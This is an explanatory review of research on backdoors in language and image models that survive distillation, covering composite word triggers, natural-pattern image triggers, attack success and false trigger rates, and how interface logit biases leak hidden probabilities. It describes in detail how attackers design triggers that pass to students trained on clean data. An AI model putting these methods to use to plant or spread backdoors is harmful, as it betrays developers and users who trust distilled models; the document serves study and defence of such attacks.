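# Backdoors that survive distillation and fine-tuning, and what model interfaces leak

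## Distillation, backdoors and what a model interface returns

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers often use distillation, which means training a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student is usually meant to be smaller and cost less to run while keeping most of the teacher's ability. But the teacher may also have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular trigger and is meant to stay hidden otherwise. The information in a model's outputs affects both whether a backdoor passes to a student and what a stranger can learn about the model by sending it requests.

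### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a language model computes one number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit means nothing alone; only its distance from the other logits matters. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution.

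In an invented example, a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the model has only three possible tokens, "Canberra" with a logit of 4, "Sydney" with 3 and "Melbourne" with 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035; at temperature 2 they are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. To produce text, the program draws a token from this distribution (or simply takes the likeliest), appends it to the prompt and starts again. If the token is "Canberra", the reader sees only that word and can't tell that "Sydney" was also fairly likely.

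A student can learn from these discarded numbers, because the ratios among the probabilities of the wrong answers show how the model generalises. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of an image classifier that is shown a BMW. It may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot".

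### Three ways to train a student

In sequence distillation the student gets text and nothing else. The teacher writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training minimises the cross-entropy of that response under the student's distribution $p_S$:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is small when the student gives high probability to each token the teacher wrote, given the tokens before it. This is ordinary fine-tuning on text written by a model. In the Australian example, the training data contain "Canberra", and the 0.260 for "Sydney" is lost. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the method for machine translation and measured how much of the teacher's probability such text covers. The one translation their search procedure picked held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability over all possible translations for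 German and English, and 2.3% for Thai and English. Their best student still lost little quality, and it ran ten times faster than its teacher.

The loss in sequence distillation needs only text, so the method works between models with different vocabularies and with teachers that are available only through a company's interface. *SODA* (2026) describes sequence distillation as the standard approach for developers who can query a closed model but cannot see its probabilities.

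Logit distillation replaces the single written token with the teacher's whole distribution $q$ at each position. Writing $c$ for the text up to that position, the loss is

$$-\sum_a q(a \mid c)\log p_S(a \mid c) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_S), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_a q(a \mid c)\log\frac{q(a \mid c)}{p_S(a \mid c)}$$

The sum runs over every token $a$ in the vocabulary. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the teacher's entropy $H(q)$ does not depend on the student, so minimising the left side amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The student now receives 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and a full set of such numbers at every position of every response. This requires access to the teacher's scores, and the two models must share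 all or a large part of their vocabulary. This level of access has no settled name. Song and Zheng call it white-box, while De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, call it grey-box and keep "white-box" for methods that also read the teacher's internal features.

Both methods usually train the student on text that it did not write. At run time it has to continue from its own words, mistakes included, and it has had no practice at that. On-policy distillation deals with the mismatch by letting the student write the response and having the teacher score it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, tried several measures of disagreement for this purpose and found that the best one depends on the task. A common choice is the KL divergence with the two models exchanged, the "reverse" KL:

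$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p_S(a \mid c)\log\frac{p_S(a \mid c)}{q(a \mid c)}$$

Forward KL, the original order, penalises a student that neglects tokens the teacher favours, while reverse KL penalises a student that favours tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates reverse KL with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small student treated as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began a mistaken line of reasoning received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received none, because it was predictable from what the student had already written.

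How much of the teacher this exposes depends on the version. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes versions that compare teacher and student over the full vocabulary, versions that compare them over only the $k$ tokens the student rates highest, and versions that use only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. The single-token version takes the least compute and is the most common. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the top-$k$ version with $k = 16$.

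Suppose the student in the Australian example gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and writes it. In the single-token version, the teacher returns the logarithm of 0.260, about −1.35, while the student's own value is −0.92. The student's value is higher, so training makes "Sydney" less likely. The teacher returns nothing about "Canberra". Song and Zheng note that a token therefore receives little direct correction when the teacher gives it a high probability but the student gives it a negligible one. A hidden behaviour that the student never begins by itself would probably pass slowly along this route, although that is an inference from how the update works and not a measurement on any backdoor.

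*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers methods in which the student writes the responses but the teacher returns only text, so the feedback has to come from the teacher's written answers. This training is on-policy because the student generates the responses, but it exposes about as little of the teacher as sequence distillation does.

### Backdoors and how to count them

Poisoning, the usual way to create a backdoor, means placing chosen examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Some examples pair the trigger with the target behaviour, many others pair ordinary inputs with ordinary responses, and the model learns both. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a grammatical pattern or a condition such as the subject of the request. The target may be a refusal, a slanted opinion, or compliance with requests the model would normally turn down.

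The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway. Neither rate is much use alone. For example, an evaluator might put 200 harmless questions to two models, each question once with the trigger and once without, and count refusals. Model A refuses 190 of the triggered questions and 4 of the plain ones, so its attack success rate is 95% and its false trigger rate is 2%. Model B refuses 190 and 180, so its rates are 95% and 90%. The two models have the same attack success rate, but Model B refuses almost everything. The trigger adds only five percentage points to its refusals, and its owner would notice the fault within minutes.

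Real models fall between these extremes. De Muri and colleagues tested a publicly available teacher with a backdoor for answering harmful requests. It answered them on 93.3% of inputs with the trigger and 12.7% of inputs without it. The second rate is high enough to make anyone collecting its responses suspicious. In their later experiments, students of a teacher with no backdoor also gave harmful answers to about 10% of harmful requests, and to about 20% after distillation on mathematics data. A false trigger rate of 10% in a student of a backdoored teacher may therefore have nothing to do with the backdoor.

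The false trigger rate also depends on which inputs the evaluator tries. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from the Qwen family to refuse whenever an instruction ended in a rare two-character string. The teachers refused on 99.5% of inputs with the string and 0.3% of plain inputs, but also on 99.0% of inputs that ended in some other two-character string. In practice, almost any short string in that position triggered the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues therefore report selectivity, which is the firing rate on the exact trigger minus the mean firing rate on similar control strings. Here it was half a percentage point. They also point to an older measure, the "false triggered rate", which counts only how often fragments of a longer trigger set off the backdoor and so is not comparable with the false trigger rate.

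Studies also differ in what they count as the target behaviour. Sumit and colleagues count a refusal only if the response begins with the exact sentence from training, which can miss a backdoor whose wording changed during distillation. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found that exact matching gave all their distilled students a score of zero, including students that had plainly learned to refuse in other words. They used a second language model as judge instead.

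### Who attacks, and what "clean data" means

The publisher of a teacher model controls its weights, and De Muri and colleagues build their attack on the fact that anyone can upload a model to a public platform. The person who distils the model chooses the prompts and runs the training. The publisher cannot control either, but can guess which popular datasets are likely to be used. Against this attacker, "clean data" can mean that no prompt contains the trigger, or that no response shows the target behaviour. Data can meet the first definition but not the second, because a teacher with a high false trigger rate will produce the target behaviour in response to prompts without the trigger. "No trigger" may also mean only that the complete trigger is absent, while its individual words appear throughout the dataset.

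An attacker may also influence some of the training data, since developers gather prompts and examples from many places. Sumit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of control. In their main setting, the attacker controls the teacher and a small share of the prompts, but the teacher writes all the responses, so the backdoor can reach the student only through the teacher. In their comparison setting, the attacker controls whole prompt-response pairs and needs no teacher. Either kind of data can pass a filter and still carry a backdoor. According to Mansurov and colleagues, inspection typically looks for benchmark questions, toxic examples, unsafe instructions and known trigger strings. These checks don't cover triggers the inspector doesn't know about. Mansurov and colleagues argue that inspectors also need to know which model wrote the data, because text with no visible connection to a teacher's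 special training may still carry its effects.

An attacker who queries a model through an interface does not take part in training. They control the prompts and any settings the interface offers, and they want a working copy of the model, a detail of its construction, or something another person typed into it. There is no poisoned dataset to inspect, so "clean" can at most describe the traffic, which consists of ordinary questions and answers that no filter has a reason to stop.

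### What comes back from a request

The most restricted interfaces return only text. Others also return top-k scores, the log-probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens at each position. Some let the caller forbid or encourage a word by setting token biases, which add a chosen number to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax. The least restricted return full logits, which anyone who downloads a model's weights can also compute. Commercial providers differ in which of these they allow.

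The options reveal more together than separately. Suppose an interface accepts biases but shows only the top token and its probability, so that the Australian prompt returns "Canberra, 0.705". If a caller adds 5 to the logit of "Melbourne", that becomes the top token, with a probability of about 0.84. A bias of $b$ multiplies a token's odds by $e^b$, so the caller can divide the new odds by $e^5$ and convert the result back to a probability. This gives 0.035, the original probability of a token the interface was not supposed to show.

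Sampled text reveals more about a teacher model as the number of samples grows. Thinking Machines points out that sampled sequences are an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so a student trained on enough of them is pursuing the same objective as one trained on the probabilities. But the number needed can be large. Suppose a backdoor raises the chance of a refusal on ordinary questions from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A thousand sampled answers will contain about one refusal, which a reader would overlook, whereas the logits show the hundredfold rise on the first question. This fits Mansurov and colleagues' finding that a refusal backdoor passed to students far more readily through logits than through text.

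Hinton and colleagues trained a small "student" network to match the softened probabilities of a large "teacher" network on images of handwritten digits that included no 3s. The student still classified about 87% of the 3s in the test set correctly. This rose to 98.6% when the researchers corrected the student's bias against answering "3", though they chose the size of the correction by its results on the same test set. The student had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. A language model also produces probabilities for every token it writes, so its output may carry information beyond the text that people read.

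## Triggers made from words and patterns that clean data already contains

In Hinton and colleagues' distillation experiment, the student could recognise a digit it had never seen because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits carried the information. If nobody puts the trigger into the student's training data, a backdoor can reach the student only in a similar way, through the teacher's outputs on other inputs. Most backdoors don't, because their triggers are absent from ordinary data, such as a coloured square in the corner of a photograph or a nonsense word in a prompt. The teacher behaves normally on every example the student trains on, so the student learns only normal behaviour. This is why distillation has a reputation for removing backdoors, though that reputation is accurate only for some triggers.

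### Patterns in photographs

Researchers first studied the question on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The attacker picks a target class, and the backdoored classifier assigns it to any picture with the trigger while classifying other pictures correctly. Yunjie Ge and colleagues introduced such attacks on distillation in 2021, in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*. Their attacker trains the teacher alongside a stand-in for the victim's future student, simulating distillation so that the backdoor passes to the student. The attacker also tunes the trigger until pictures stamped with it are classified as the target class.

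In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) trace several later attacks to this design, including one on language models. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) describes a variant in which the backdoor is dormant in the teacher, so a platform that tests the published teacher finds nothing wrong. The trigger works only in the student, after a developer has distilled the model on harmless pictures.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, search for a trigger among patterns that images already contain, rather than designing one. Their method looks at one aspect of an image, either a small patch at a fixed position or the coarse, low-frequency variation across the whole image, and finds a version of it that a few per cent of the training images nearly share. The attacker changes those images' labels to the target class, without altering any pixels, and trains the teacher.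 To activate the backdoor later, the attacker replaces the same aspect of any image with the shared version.

The victim distils this teacher on clean, unaltered photographs, but some of them contain the trigger pattern by chance. The teacher tends to assign those to the target class, and the student learns to do the same.

Lee and colleagues compared this with four artificial triggers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The artificial triggers were a stamped patch, a blended image, a fake reflection and a slight warping of the picture. All four worked on at least 96% of triggered pictures in the teachers, but on less than 1% in the students. The natural patterns worked on nearly 100% in the teachers and on 94.8% to 99.0% in the students, across two teacher-student pairs. (The paper's text gives over 96% for both pairs, which is inconsistent with its own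 figure of 94.8%.) The backdoors also reduced accuracy on normal pictures somewhat. One student with the patch backdoor classified 68.5% of them correctly, against 70.5% for a student of a clean teacher.

The researchers also identified the internal channels that contribute most to the target class when the trigger is present, and measured how active those channels were on 20,000 ordinary pictures. For the artificial triggers, the channels were among the least active, never above the 22nd percentile. For the natural patterns, they were between the 28th and 79th percentiles. Ordinary pictures therefore activate the part of the network that holds the natural backdoor, and a student that imitates the teacher on such pictures copies that part too.

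The backdoor can transfer even when the victim distills on a different dataset from the attacker's. Students distilled on COCO photographs responded to the trigger every time. Those distilled on computer-generated images responded 95% to 100% of the time, although they classified only about 15% of normal pictures correctly. When the distillation data covered only fifty ImageNet classes, the backdoor transferred if the target class was among them, but the response rate fell to zero if it was not. Lee and colleagues conclude that removing the target class removed the pattern's support in the data. But the pattern was never confined to pictures of one class, so it should still have appeared in the remaining pictures. The zero may only mean that a student trained without the target class does not predict that class.

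### Triggers that fool any model

A high attack success rate in the student does not prove that the student inherited a backdoor. Even without a backdoor, an image classifier can be vulnerable to a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes it misclassify most images the pattern is added to. A pattern found with one network often works on others. Tuning a trigger until images land in the target class may well produce such a pattern, which would then work on the student even if it had inherited no backdoor.

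As a control, Wang and Zhao tested the trigger from Ge and colleagues' method on clean models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the trigger sent 85% to 97% of pictures to the target class in clean models and 90% to 97% in students distilled from the backdoored teacher. On this dataset, then, the backdoored teacher and simulated student added little or nothing to the effect of the trigger alone.

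On larger pictures, from fifty ImageNet classes, the pattern alone achieved a success rate of only about 1%. The backdoored teacher's students had success rates of 54% to 96%, but the attack also made the models much less accurate. The teacher's accuracy on normal pictures fell from 74% to 27%. One student had a success rate of 96% but an accuracy of 14%. It assigned almost every picture to the target class whether or not the trigger was present, and adding the trigger raised its average probability for that class by less than nine points.

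These figures come from Wang and Zhao's own implementation, because Ge and colleagues did not publish their code. Wang and Zhao also limited the trigger to a fainter range of pixel values than any Ge and colleagues tested. This may explain part of the damage on the larger images, but it makes the CIFAR-10 result more convincing, because even the fainter pattern fooled clean models.

Wang and Zhao suspect that the dormant backdoor in *Taught Well Learned Ill* has the same fault. They think the teacher learns to ignore an adversarial pattern but the student doesn't, so the pattern works on the student as it would on any model not trained to ignore it. They built a simplified version that contains only the tuned pattern and the training to ignore it. Its students reached a success rate of 50% only when the pattern already raised a clean teacher's probability for the target class by 88 points.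 Much weaker patterns gave under 5%. This shows that masking an adversarial pattern is enough to produce the reported effect. The full method may still do more, because the simplified version leaves out the simulated student, the most elaborate part of the method.

The objection does not apply to every image backdoor. Wang and Zhao constructed a trigger that caused clean models to assign fewer than 6% of pictures to the target class. They trained it into a teacher by fine-tuning with very small steps, and distilled students then responded to it on 61% to nearly 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 70% to 99% of ImageNet pictures. The students' response depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of each training step) used to fine-tune the teacher. At the ordinary rate, the teacher responded to the trigger every time, but the students did so only about 4% of the time. With steps a hundred times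 smaller, the teacher's rate stayed near 100% and the students' rose above 97%. Fine-tuning the teacher with small steps also led students to respond to a plain white square, which clean models ignore, at rates of 75% to 91%.

The last result seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that a backdoor triggered by a stamped patch does not survive distillation. The datasets and training procedures differ, but the most likely explanation is Wang and Zhao's suggestion that abrupt training ties the backdoor to the trigger and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, while gentle training also alters the teacher's probabilities on ordinary pictures. The student can learn from those altered probabilities, so a backdoor can pass to it even when the trigger never occurs in clean data, provided the backdoor affects the teacher's behaviour on that data.

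Lee and colleagues report no success rate for their natural patterns on a clean model, and that entry is blank in their main comparison. As an indirect check, they blurred or compressed the pictures. This cut the success rate of a true adversarial perturbation from 83% to between 0.2% and 35%, while the natural patterns stayed above 99%. The natural patterns are therefore unlikely to depend on fragile pixel-level changes, though testing them on an unattacked network would have settled this more directly.

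### Why an unusual word leaves no trace

Attackers can also choose between strange and familiar triggers for language models. De Muri and colleagues first tested strange ones. They took six existing backdoors in Llama 2 models, most of them from a public benchmark collection, and distilled each teacher on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions that developers often use for training. The triggers included invented words, unusual combinations of words, a statement of the year and a particular topic. The attack success rate stayed below 6% in every student. Students and teachers scored about the same on general benchmarks, so the distillation itself had worked.

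The loss in logit distillation shows why. If $d(c)$ is the frequency with which a context $c$ occurs in the student's training data, and $q$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, the student minimises

$$L = \sum_c d(c)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

A context that contains a nonsense word has $d(c) = 0$, so its term drops out of the sum, however extreme the teacher's behaviour is there. Full access to the teacher's probabilities does not help transfer the backdoor, because distillation never queries the teacher on a prompt that contains the trigger. If the teacher also behaves like a clean model on all other prompts, the student's training is identical to distillation from a clean model.

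If the trigger were a single common word, $d(c)$ would be large, but the teacher would misbehave on thousands of ordinary prompts, and anyone who read a sample of its answers would notice. De Muri and colleagues avoid this with a composite trigger called T-MTB, made of several words that are each common in the dataset the victim is likely to use but rarely appear all together. The teacher shows the target behaviour openly only when all the words are present. Each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly, usually not enough to change its answer, and many prompts contain one of the words.

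An invented example shows how small shifts can add up. Suppose that on English prompts a teacher gives a French reply odds of 1 to 10,000, and that each of three trigger words multiplies those odds by 20. With one of the words in the prompt, the probability of French is 0.2%, so a reader would have to check about 500 such replies to find one in French. Multiplying the odds by 20 adds about 3 to the logit of a French reply, and a student with access to the teacher's probabilities can learn this increase from every prompt that contains the word. If the student learns the three increases separately and adds them together, a prompt with all three words multiplies the odds by 8,000, and the student replies in French 44% of the time, even if it was never trained on a prompt containing all three. Real models don't combine words this neatly, but the attack relies on this kind of generalisation.

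De Muri and colleagues probably strengthened the effect of single words by removing every ordinary training example that contained any of the trigger words when they trained the backdoor into the teacher. During this training, the words therefore appeared only in poisoned examples, which gave the teacher no practice at treating one of them as harmless.

### How much of the backdoor arrived

The experiments cover two backdoors. The jailbreaking backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers tested it on 300 such requests in ten categories. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only the top grade counted as harmful. The other backdoor makes the model answer in French, and the researchers tested it on 500 real user prompts. French replies are harmless, but they make a useful test because a model trained on English data would not normally produce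 them. Each figure is an average over three runs.

In the main experiments, the teacher and the student were Llama 3 models, and the student trained on one of four datasets: Alpaca, ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share), CodeAlpaca (programming tasks), or a set of mathematics problems. The table gives results, in percentages, for a trigger whose words the researchers chose for Alpaca.

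| Student's dataset | Harmful answers, trigger present | Harmful answers, no trigger | Harmful answers, student of a clean teacher | French replies, trigger present | French replies, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 62.8 | 1.9 |
| ShareGPT | 7.8 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 3.5 |
| CodeAlpaca | 8.9 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 50.2 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics | 24.0 | 15.8 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 0.2 |

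The teachers responded to the trigger on 99.0% of harmful requests and 92.1% of the prompts for French. Distillation therefore removed much of the backdoor, and far more of the jailbreaking behavior than of the French behavior.

De Muri and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaking backdoor passes to students in almost all cases, even when they are trained on a dataset the attacker did not foresee. Comparison with students of a clean teacher weakens this conclusion. On ShareGPT the trigger does raise harmful answers from 2.2% to 7.8%, but students of a clean teacher already give harmful answers 9.0% of the time. The same holds for CodeAlpaca. The backdoored teacher had extra practice at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so its students refuse more often than usual. The trigger only returns them to the normal level, so an attacker would gain nothing on either dataset. On the mathematics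 data, two-thirds of the 24.0% that looks like the best transfer occurs without any trigger.

Only the Alpaca student shows a jailbreaking backdoor of practical interest, with a rise from 1.9% to 23.9% against a normal level of 10%. Students of a clean teacher almost never reply in French, so the French results need no such adjustment. A trigger designed for Alpaca made a student trained on programming tasks reply in French half the time. The researchers attribute this to words that the datasets share because they are all in English.

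A victim who checked the teacher before using it would have found few warning signs. The French teacher scored within three points of the original model on all three benchmarks tested. The jailbreaking teachers also stayed within three points on two of them, but scored eight to ten points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

The student's trainer can unknowingly change the outcome a good deal. Larger training steps raised the jailbreaking rate on Alpaca from 24% to 60% and then 79%. They also lowered the student's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 0.60 to 0.51 and 0.38. Few developers would therefore keep the worst of these students. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, larger steps raised the rate from roughly 23% to 48% and lowered the MMLU score by only 0.02. No choice of training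 length, step size or batch size removed the backdoor.

### Other models and false triggers

De Muri and colleagues repeated both experiments on three more pairs of models, using the Alpaca dataset. The two figures in the French column for Llama 2 are identical to those in the Llama 3 result above, although the teachers' rates differ. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, trigger present | Harmful answers, no trigger | French replies, trigger present | French replies, no trigger |
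|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3 | 5.1 | 62.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 21.1 | 68.6 | 3.3 |

Only the Llama 2 student has a jailbreaking backdoor that fits the usual definition, although the attack success rates alone suggest that jailbreaking passes to all three students, and best to Qwen. The Llama 2 student answers 25.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5.1% without it. The trigger has no effect on the Mistral student, which answers about a fifth of harmful requests either way, and chance alone could move either figure by about two points in a single run of 300 requests. The Qwen student gives harmful answers to 45.3% of requests without the trigger. The trigger adds a real 18 points, but the backdoor isn't hidden, and an attacker who wanted harmful answers could simply ask for them.

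De Muri and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen and Mistral students lost their alignment even without the trigger, but still count the results as evidence that the method works across model families. The results for the French backdoor support that claim. All three students reply in French to about half to two-thirds of triggered prompts and to fewer than 4% of the others. The Mistral student has the highest rate, though it comes from a different company than its teacher, so the backdoor can evidently pass between models that do not share a common origin.

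The difference between the two behaviours probably comes from what the student already tends to do. Most models can answer harmful requests but refuse because of training that further fine-tuning easily weakens, even on harmless data. A student can therefore stop refusing for reasons unrelated to the trigger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the teacher's backdoor from this general loss of refusals. An English-speaking model has no comparable tendency to switch to French.

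All these rates compare prompts that contain every trigger word with prompts that have no added trigger words. Measuring selectivity as Sumit and colleagues do would also require testing prompts with only one or two of the words. Those tests matter more than usual for a composite trigger, because the method depends on single words having some effect.

### How often the words have to occur

If single words carry the backdoor, a student trained on fewer of them should inherit less of it. De Muri and colleagues tested this by dividing the Alpaca dataset into examples with and without trigger words. They distilled a student on only the examples without trigger words, then added the others back in stages. The attack success rate rose steadily with the share of examples that contained a trigger word, for both jailbreaking and French.

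A further experiment grouped examples by how many of the three trigger words they contain. The researchers added examples with all three words first, then those with two, then those with one. Most of the transfer came with the last group, which is also much the largest. Each word occurs about 3,800 to 5,400 times in Alpaca, and 128 examples contain all three. The teacher would have openly shown the target behaviour on those 128 examples, but the result is evidence that the student did not learn the backdoor from them alone. Triggers designed for ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca are further evidence, because they also passed to students although their words never all occur together in those datasets. (Sumit and colleagues studied students that do see the complete trigger.) In both this experiment and the earlier one, each stage added examples without removing any, so the student also trained on more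 data overall, and some of the rise in transfer may come from longer training.

As expected, trigger words that occur more often in the dataset generally gave better transfer, most clearly for the French backdoor, although no single rule for choosing them worked best on every dataset. A one-word trigger transferred poorly. In the main experiments, De Muri and colleagues used whichever rule had produced the highest success rate in the student for each dataset and backdoor, stating that they wanted the worst case. An attacker who had to choose a rule in advance, without seeing the victim's student, should expect somewhat lower success rates than those in the tables.

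### Guessing the victim's dataset

An attacker who doesn't know which dataset the victim will use can prepare for several. De Muri and colleagues built triggers that combined common words from two, three and four datasets. For jailbreaking, the ShareGPT student's success rate was 7.8% when the trigger used only words chosen for Alpaca. It rose to 37.7% when words chosen for ShareGPT were added, and to 59.9% when words for CodeAlpaca were added as well. Its false trigger rate was then 6.4%, so here the trigger raised harmful answers far above the 9% of an ordinary student. With the same additions, the CodeAlpaca student's success rate rose from 8.9% to 36.9%.

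Extending the trigger to cover more datasets somewhat weakened the attack on others. The Alpaca student's rate fell from 23.9% to 16.9% as the trigger grew to cover three datasets. The French backdoor's rate on Alpaca fell further, from 62.8% to 31.1% with three datasets and to 12.9% with four, while its rate on ShareGPT rose from 13.4% to above 60%. The French backdoor remained weak on mathematics throughout, and even a trigger that included words chosen for the mathematics data produced French in less than 1% of that student's replies.

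In these tests the researchers inserted the whole pool of words into each prompt, so a trigger for three datasets was about three times as long as a trigger for one. The gain on ShareGPT may come partly from the trigger's greater length. Nine words scattered over a prompt are also easier to spot, although by then the student is already in use and the attacker writes the prompt.

The attack thus depends on several conditions. The attacker trains the teacher and controls all the data that instils the backdoor; De Muri and colleagues leave open whether poisoning a small part of a teacher's training data would be enough. The attacker must also predict at least roughly what data the victim will train on, which is plausible for popular public datasets but much less so for a company's private prompts. Finally, the victim must use logit distillation, which is realistic if anyone can download the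 teacher's weights but impossible if the teacher is behind an interface that returns only text.

The need for probabilities is easy to overlook. In De Muri and colleagues' experiments, the student models learned from logits. But Mansurov and colleagues, who later used the same composite trigger to compare ways of distilling one teacher, describe those experiments as sequence distillation.

The figures here come from the 2025 version of the paper. The later version, for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, keeps the main conclusion and tests more model sizes. It also examines cases in which the backdoor fails to transfer, and possible defences, which the earlier version had left for future work. Its summary states the point about guesswork more cautiously, saying that the backdoor can "often" transfer when the attacker has only partial information about the dataset.

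## One backdoored teacher, four ways of distilling

De Muri and colleagues changed the trigger, the dataset and the models, but their students always learned from the teacher's probabilities. In 2026, Mansurov and colleagues tested whether text alone would carry the same backdoor by distilling one teacher both from its probabilities and from its text. They ran the same test on a second hidden property, knowledge of benchmark questions, and concluded that the two properties pass to students by different routes. Their evidence is strong for the backdoor and much weaker for the benchmark knowledge.

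### The backdoor passes through logits

The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, small open models from Alibaba and Google. Each taught two students, one a fresh copy of the model the teacher was trained from and the other a smaller model from the same family. The researchers trained the teachers to answer with a fixed refusal sentence whenever a trigger appeared. They used four triggers, each in a separate teacher: an invented word, two arbitrary five-digit numbers, and a composite of three common words in the style of De Muri and colleagues. Every teacher refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts.

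Four students each trained on 3,000 examples. Two got general-knowledge questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions written by people, with the teacher's answers. The other two got lists of numbers that the teacher had continued, which can carry traits even though they have no readable content. In each pair, one student learned from the text and the other from the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at every position. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, on what appear to be 200 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts containing the trigger that the students refused, averaged over all four.

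| Trigger | Original models | Numbers, text | Dolly, text | Numbers, logits | Dolly, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 21.5 |
| First number | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 15.3 | 22.0 |
| Second number | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 11.8 | 23.1 |
| Composite | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 57.5 |

Across all triggers, the original models refused 2.19% of triggered prompts, the students trained on text 1.72%, and the students trained on logits 20.47%. The highest rate was 85.5%, in the Gemma-4B student that learned the composite trigger from logits on Dolly. That student refused 4% of prompts without the trigger. When trained on text instead, Gemma-4B refused 1.5% of triggered prompts, the same rate as before distillation.

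Almost every figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little. The gap between text and logits is too large and regular for the lack of repeat runs to matter. With Dolly data, logits gave a higher rate than text for every student and every trigger.

In Mansurov and colleagues' results, both the structure of the hidden property and the distillation data affected what passed to the student, although they conclude that the structure decides this and not the data. The composite trigger, whose words they picked for their frequency in the distillation data, reached 57.5% with Dolly and 5.0% with number sequences. They had also guessed that a numeric trigger would pass best through number sequences. On that data, both numeric triggers did score higher than the invented word, though a single student at 35% accounts for much of the first one's lead.

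The experiment can't show how specific the inherited backdoors are, because the researchers compared triggered prompts only with plain ones, not with prompts containing some other stray word or number. A student that had learned to refuse any prompt with something out of place would also score well on this test. This is a real possibility, since Sumit and colleagues' teachers refused after almost any two-character string. Some of the students' replies also suggest that they may have been reacting to something out of place. In 14 of 60 refusals by Qwen3-1.7B students to the three single-string triggers, the student blamed the inserted string, for example by objecting that a five-digit number was not a valid year. The counts match those for the students trained on number sequences alone.

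### Three refusals in three thousand answers

Suppose, as before, that a backdoor raises the chance of a refusal on ordinary questions from 0.00001 to 0.001, measured here at the first token. A dataset of 3,000 sampled answers will contain about 3 refusals on average, and about one such dataset in twenty will contain none. Logit distillation records the 0.001 probability for all 3,000 answers. Keeping only the 1,000 most likely tokens still includes the refusal token, because at most 1,000 tokens can have a probability of 0.001 or more.

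The difference is not that logits push the student harder. In both methods, the loss changes with the student's logit for a token $a$ by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a} = p_S(a \mid c) - t_a$$

where $t_a$ is the target. With text, $t_a$ is 1 if the teacher wrote the token and 0 if it did not; with logits, it is the teacher's probability. For a student that starts at 0.00001, three refusals in the text give three upward pushes of nearly 1 and 2,997 tiny downward ones, which total 2.97. With logits, the student gets 3,000 upward pushes of 0.00099, which also total 2.97.

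The pushes do differ in what the student can learn from them. Suppose the 0.001 is an average, and the teacher's probability of refusing is 0.01 on the 300 questions that contain one word of a composite trigger and almost zero on the other 2,700. The text still contains three refusals, each to a dozen-word question, and nothing marks which word was responsible. The logits show a higher probability of refusal on all 300 questions that contain the word than on the 2,700 that don't.

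The invented 0.001 is in a realistic range. On prompts without a trigger, Mansurov and colleagues' Qwen teachers gave each token of the fixed refusal sentence a typical probability of about 0.76, given the tokens before it. Over about twenty tokens, that makes the probability of the whole sentence a few in a thousand. For the Gemma teachers, it is less than one in ten thousand.

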